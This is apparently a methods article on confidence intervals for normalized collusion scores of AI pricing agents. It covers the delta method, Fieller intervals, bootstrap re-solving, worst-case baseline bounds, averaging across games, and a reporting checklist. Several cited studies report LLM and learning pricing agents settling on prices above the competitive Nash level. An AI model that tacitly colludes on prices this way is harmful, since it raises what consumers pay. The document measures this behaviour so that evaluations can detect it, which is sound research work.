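Comparisons between models on the same game need a separate calculation because the models share the baseline b. The difference between two scores is (x₁ − x₂) / (m − b), so b affects only the denominator. The scores for the Claude and DeepSeek markets differ by 0.55, and a baseline error of 0.003 changes that difference by about 0.014. Adding the two models' separate baseline errors would give 0.024.

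### The delta method

The delta method replaces the score formula with a straight line near the estimate, using the sensitivities derived earlier. If the estimates of the outcome x, the baseline b and the upper extreme m have independent random errors, then

Var(s) ≈ [Var(x) + (1 − s)² Var(b) + s² Var(m)] / (m − b)²

The 95 per cent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. If b and m come from the same simulation runs, the evaluator must add 2s(1 − s) Cov(b, m) inside the brackets. If the test runs and the baseline runs share random conditions, such as demand shocks, the evaluator subtracts 2(1 − s) Cov(x, b), so sharing conditions usually makes the score more precise.

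The delta method's linear approximation is poor when headroom is small compared with its standard error. Suppose x is 0.52 with a standard error of 0.005, b is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.010, and m is exactly 0.54. The score is 0.5, and the delta method gives an interval of [0.15, 0.85]. This interval lies above zero, which suggests that the agents did better than equilibrium. But x exceeds b by only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.011, so the difference is 1.8 standard errors from zero and isn't significant at the 5 per cent level.

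*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reports simulations in which delta-method intervals contained the true value less often than stated when the denominator was close to zero, even with fairly large samples. The output doesn't show when this happens. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends the method only if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator. The example above meets that condition, with a standard error of a quarter of the denominator. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a score is above zero should compare x with b directly.

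### Fieller's interval

Fieller's method avoids dividing by an uncertain number. A candidate score ρ implies that the agents' payoff should be (1 − ρ)b + ρm. The method keeps every ρ whose implied payoff is compatible with the observed one:

|x − (1 − ρ)b − ρm| ≤ 1.96 √[Var(x) + (1 − ρ)² Var(b) + ρ² Var(m)]

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation for the ends of the interval. In the example, the ends are −0.09 and 0.77. This interval includes zero, which agrees with the direct comparison.

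If the baseline's standard error is 0.025, the headroom of 0.04 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, and Fieller's method gives a confidence set containing every score below 0.83 and every score above 3.17. The evaluator can discard the scores above 3.17, because they would require an equilibrium better than the best possible outcome. The remaining scores have no lower limit, because the true baseline could be so close to 0.54 that the denominator is almost zero. The delta method gives [−0.16, 1.16] for the same data, which looks like an ordinary, imprecise result.

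An unbounded interval is correct here. Franz cites a theorem showing that any method which always returns a finite interval for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. If an evaluator computes Fieller intervals for many games and publishes only the finite ones, the published intervals can miss their stated level in the same way.

Fieller's method kept coverage close to 95 per cent throughout Franz's simulations, which used normally distributed data. For skewed payoffs, Franz recommends a version that replaces 1.96 with a cut-off found by bootstrap, then solves the same quadratic. Neither version handles bounded errors, which have no variance to put into the formula.

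### Resample, solve again, rescore

When the baseline comes from an empirical game, simulation noise affects the payoffs, the equilibrium and possibly the upper extreme. A bootstrap can follow the noise through all three:

1. Resample the simulation runs for each profile and average them into a new payoff table.
2. Solve the new table with the same solver, starting point and selection rule.
3. Resample the agents' test runs in the same way.
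4. Calculate the score from the new outcome, baseline and extreme.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Step 2 distinguishes this procedure from the bootstrap for regret, which keeps the candidate equilibrium fixed.

The procedure works if small changes in the payoffs cause small, smooth changes in the baseline. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) proves that, when the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, the standard bootstrap is consistent if and only if the calculated quantity is fully differentiable at the true values. An equilibrium that jumps when the true payoffs change slightly does not meet this condition.

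In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 0.05. If the estimated gain is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, it is negative in about 16 per cent of the resampled tables. In those tables, a solver that starts at mutual cooperation stays there, and the score is undefined because there is no headroom. In the rest, the solver moves to mutual defection, and percentiles of the defined scores would describe only these tables.

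More simulation runs solve this problem if the true gain is 0.05, but not if it is exactly zero. With a true gain of zero, the share of resampled tables that lead to mutual cooperation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, no matter how many runs the evaluator collects.

To fix this, the evaluator should sort the results by the strategies played and, if they form separate groups, report an interval for each group. Averaging the strategies across groups doesn't help, because the average may not be an equilibrium. For example, if half the resampled tables of Bach or Stravinsky led to each pure equilibrium, the average would have each player choose between the two options with equal probability, which isn't an equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues do average the strategies, but only to decide which profiles to simulate next.

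A bootstrap also misses bias. Ma and colleagues show that when fitted models supply some of the payoffs, errors in those models pass directly into the equilibrium. Resampling the simulation runs doesn't reveal an error that the fitted model makes every time. Ma and colleagues' method corrects the payoff table before solving the game, which leaves only smaller, higher-order effects of the model errors.

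### Worst-case bounds over a set of baselines

For bounded errors, the evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for every admissible baseline and report the lowest and highest ends. Economists call this problem partial identification, meaning that the data limit a quantity to a range but can't determine where in the range it lies. When the agents' payoff is below the upper extreme, the score always falls as the baseline rises, so the evaluator only needs to calculate the intervals at the two ends of the baseline's range.

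The range can come from several places:

- For a price solver that converges from below and from above, the last prices of the two runs bracket the Nash price.
- For a small payoff table, a complete list of equilibria gives the lowest and highest baseline.
- For an estimated table with payoff error τ, the table's 2τ-equilibria include every true equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues add that none of these profiles has a regret above 4τ in the true game.
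- For a table that no solver can handle, coarse correlated equilibria give outer limits.

The third option requires every estimated payoff in the table to be within τ of its true value at the same time. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues note that noise matters much more when the analyst wants all the equilibria rather than one, because each payoff is another chance for a misleading estimate.

These bounds are too wide. In a small auction game that Wellman and colleagues simulated 20 times per profile, the 95 per cent bound on payoff error was about 5.6, although the computed equilibrium's true regret was only 0.01. If the range of baselines reaches the best possible outcome, the collusion index has no lower limit.

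The same trade-off arises in studies of real markets. *Econometric Inference on a Large Bayesian Game with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2014) builds confidence sets that allow for players who regret their choices once they learn what the others knew. The sets become more conservative as the possible regret grows, but ignoring that regret can make the inference invalid.

### The four-seller market worked through

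The errors in this example are assumed, not taken from Lee's study. Mean profit has a 95 per cent interval of ±0.004 from the test runs. The Nash profit of 0.0815 could be wrong by up to 0.003, which corresponds to a price error of about 0.0125. The monopoly profit of 0.2011 is exact.

For a mean profit of 0.170, the calculation is:

1. The score is (0.170 − 0.0815) / 0.1196 = 0.74.
2. With an exact baseline, profits of 0.166 and 0.174 give an interval of [0.71, 0.77].
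3. The lowest score combines the lowest profit with the highest baseline: (0.166 − 0.0845) / (0.2011 − 0.0845) = 0.70.
4. The highest score combines the highest profit with the lowest baseline: (0.174 − 0.0785) / (0.2011 − 0.0785) = 0.78.

The table repeats this for two mean profits close to the Nash level.

| Mean profit | Score | Interval with an exact baseline | Interval with baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
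| 0.170 | 0.74 | [0.71, 0.77] | [0.70, 0.78] |
| 0.087 | 0.05 | [0.01, 0.08] | [−0.01, 0.10] |
| 0.084 | 0.02 | [−0.01, 0.05] | [−0.04, 0.08] |

Including the baseline error widens the first interval by about 20 per cent and the other two by about 74 per cent. This doesn't change the conclusion at 0.170, but at 0.087 an evaluator who treats the baseline as exact would report slight collusion, even though the full interval includes zero.

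More test runs would narrow the interval, but at a mean profit of 0.084, even an unlimited number would leave it about 0.05 wide. Once the random error is smaller than the baseline error, computing time is better spent on the solver.

An error of 0.003 in the monopoly profit would instead widen the interval at 0.170 to [0.68, 0.80] and leave the one at 0.084 unchanged to two decimal places.

The full intervals are slightly wider than they need to be, because the true baseline can't be at both ends of its range at once. In this example, a 90 per cent interval for profit is enough to give the score 95 per cent coverage, and the last interval shrinks to [−0.03, 0.07]. Using the 90 per cent interval isn't safe when the baseline's range is narrow compared with the random error.

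### What evaluations report in 2026

Most evaluations treat the baseline as exact and report only the variation between trials. Franz calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it for ratios with a noisy denominator. The method is adequate when the equilibrium is unique and the solver has found it almost exactly, because the denominator then has practically no error.

Several pricing studies meet that condition. Lee resamples the 20 runs of each market 10,000 times while holding the Nash profit fixed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* uses Welch's t-test to compare two prompts, with 21 runs each. Its main comparison is between average prices, so an error in the Nash price couldn't affect the test, but it would affect the statement that 76 per cent of runs with the first prompt ended above the Nash price.

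*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports results from ten runs per condition as the percentage by which prices exceed a Nash price of about 1.47. Its two patient agents settled at an average of 1.80, or 22 per cent above Nash. The more precise Nash price of 1.4729 gives the same rounded figure. This measure doesn't divide by the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, so it can't become unstable when that gap is small. But it doesn't show how close the agents came to full collusion.

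Even with an exact baseline, the interval must use the right unit of observation. Lee found correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 between different 50-period segments of the same run, so counts each run as one observation. Treating the 50 scored periods as independent could make the interval up to seven times too narrow.

In their study of payoff tables, Sinishaw and colleagues report Student-t intervals over 12 to 30 trials per game. These intervals are adequate for a prisoner's dilemma, which has one equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, the interval describes the score relative to the worst symmetric equilibrium, and running more trials would not show how the score would change relative to a different equilibrium. For the team games with tied payoffs, evaluators should report the range of equilibrium payoffs alongside the interval.

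In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) give an example where the choice of equilibrium matters far more than sampling error. They built empirical games in which each strategy combines a pretrained pricing policy with a rule for adapting it during play. For one set of ten Q-learning strategies, they simulated 40 sampled games with 100 runs each. The 95 per cent intervals for each strategy's average performance against all ten extended less than half a percentage point either side of the estimate. But the game had a pure equilibrium with a collusion index of about 70 per cent and a mixed one with about 50 per cent.

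Luo and colleagues set the zero of their index at the one-round Nash profit, so this difference is a finding rather than an error. If an evaluator instead set zero at an equilibrium of the empirical game, sellers with a collusion index of 80 per cent would score 0.60 against the mixed equilibrium and 0.33 against the pure one. A confidence interval around either score would leave out most of the uncertainty.

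Bichler and colleagues count how many markets end inside their band of equilibrium prices. This simple form of worst-case bound is enough when the only question is whether prices are competitive.

Official guidance on uncertainty estimates is general. Executive Gov reports that a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. NIST's *New Report* lists reliance on implicit assumptions as a weakness of common benchmark analyses. Often, one such assumption is that the baseline is exact.

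### Averages over many games

There are two common ways to combine scores from several games. The mean of ratios calculates a score for each game and averages the scores. The ratio of sums adds up the gains over the baselines and divides by the total headroom:

S = Σ(xᵢ − bᵢ) / Σ(mᵢ − bᵢ)

This is the same as weighting each score by its game's headroom. An error δ in one baseline changes S by about (1 − S)δ divided by the total headroom. In the mean of ratios, the same error is divided by that game's own headroom and the number of games, so a game with very little headroom can account for most of the error in the mean.

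Suppose two games have a headroom of 1 and a score of 0.6, and a third has a headroom of 0.05 and a score of 0.2. The solver then returns a baseline for the third game that is too high by 0.02:

| | Correct baselines | Third baseline too high by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 0.467 | 0.289 |
| Ratio of sums | 0.590 | 0.586 |

The ratio of sums, however, depends on the units. If a designer multiplied all the payoffs in one game by 100, that game would determine almost the whole result. Dividing each game's payoffs by their full range before adding them prevents this, and the range doesn't depend on the baseline. Even then, the ratio of sums measures the share of the total available gain that the agents captured, while the mean of ratios describes performance in a typical game.

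Within a single game, the evaluator should average the numerators and denominators separately across batches, then divide once. If ten batches each produce a baseline and the evaluator averages their ten scores instead, one batch with an unusually small denominator can distort the result. In Franz's simulations, averaging individual ratios produced biased estimates, and interval coverage worsened as the sample grew from 20 to 500. Trimming the extreme ratios didn't remove the bias.

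Averaging over games also reduces independent random errors, but it can leave bounded errors as large as before. If 25 games each have an independent random error of ±0.05, the mean has an error of ±0.01. If each has a bounded error of ±0.05, the mean could still be wrong by 0.05, because the errors may all go in the same direction. For example, a solver that always starts from the monopoly price may stop at too high a price in every game. The safe interval for the mean runs from the average of the lowest possible scores to the average of the highest, widened at each end by the mean's random error.

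Variation between games also adds uncertainty if the benchmark is meant to represent a wider class of games. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models that separate the sources of variance in benchmark results and estimate the difficulty of each test item. An evaluator could use such a model on equilibrium scores to separate differences between games from noise between trials.

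The results should list games with undefined scores separately. In their robot study, Sinishaw and colleagues leave some conflicts out of the mean score, so agents could fail in those conflicts without affecting the mean. They also report how often the robots agreed, which doesn't depend on the baseline.

Omissions can also affect the raw results. The robot study's average completion times exclude trials that reached the limit of 100 steps. For Qwen2.5-VL, the simple priority rule averaged 18.13 steps with 9 of its 500 trials excluded, while the model's decisions averaged 15.37 with none excluded. Counting each excluded trial as 100 steps raises the rule's average to 19.60 and the model's advantage from 2.76 steps to 4.23.

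Evaluators should set the minimum headroom, as a multiple of the possible baseline error, before they see any scores.

### A reporting checklist

A reader needs the following to judge or recalculate a normalized score:

- The score formula, including whether it uses prices or profits, and individual or joint payoffs.
- The game that defines the baseline: one round or repeated, with its full set of allowed strategies or prices.
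- The solver, its starting points, its tolerance and the number of rounds it took, along with any failed runs.
- Every equilibrium found, whether the list is complete, and the selection rule, with the date or stage at which the evaluator chose it.
- The baseline, the upper extreme and the headroom in payoff units, each with its possible error.
- The largest regret at the baseline, and how the evaluator searched for profitable deviations.
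- The number of independent runs and the unit that the interval treats as one observation.
- Two intervals for the score, one with the baseline taken as exact and one with its error included.
- The rule for averaging over games, the minimum headroom, and the raw results of every game left out.

For the worked example, an evaluator could report much of this in a few lines: "Mean profit was 0.084 (95 per cent interval 0.080 to 0.088, 20 runs). Nash profit is 0.0815, accurate to within 0.003, and monopoly profit is 0.2011. The score is 0.02, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.05 if we treat Nash profit as exact and −0.04 to 0.08 if we allow for its error."

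### When to publish raw payoffs and regret instead

A normalized score does more harm than good in any of these situations:

- The interval for the headroom includes zero, or the headroom is below the minimum set in advance.
- No solver has found an equilibrium, and the outer limits on the baseline leave the sign of the score undecided.
- A player can gain more than the tolerance by deviating from the computed baseline.
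- The score changes sign between equilibria, and the evaluator didn't choose a selection rule in advance.
- Nobody has searched for the outcome that is supposed to score 1.

The agents' average payoffs are still informative in these cases, and so is each agent's regret against the others' observed play. Calculating this regret requires a best response but not an equilibrium, so errors in the baseline can't affect it.

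Bichler and colleagues report NashConv, which is usually the sum of the players' regrets, in profit units for 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms. It exceeded 5 per cent of one firm's monopoly profit in only three markets, with values of 217, 87 and 47, and was at most 7.1 in all the others. The highest value came from two copies of the UCB algorithm, whose prices stayed near the top of the allowed range. Regret alone wouldn't show whether those prices were too high or too low, so an evaluator has to publish the payoffs or prices with it.
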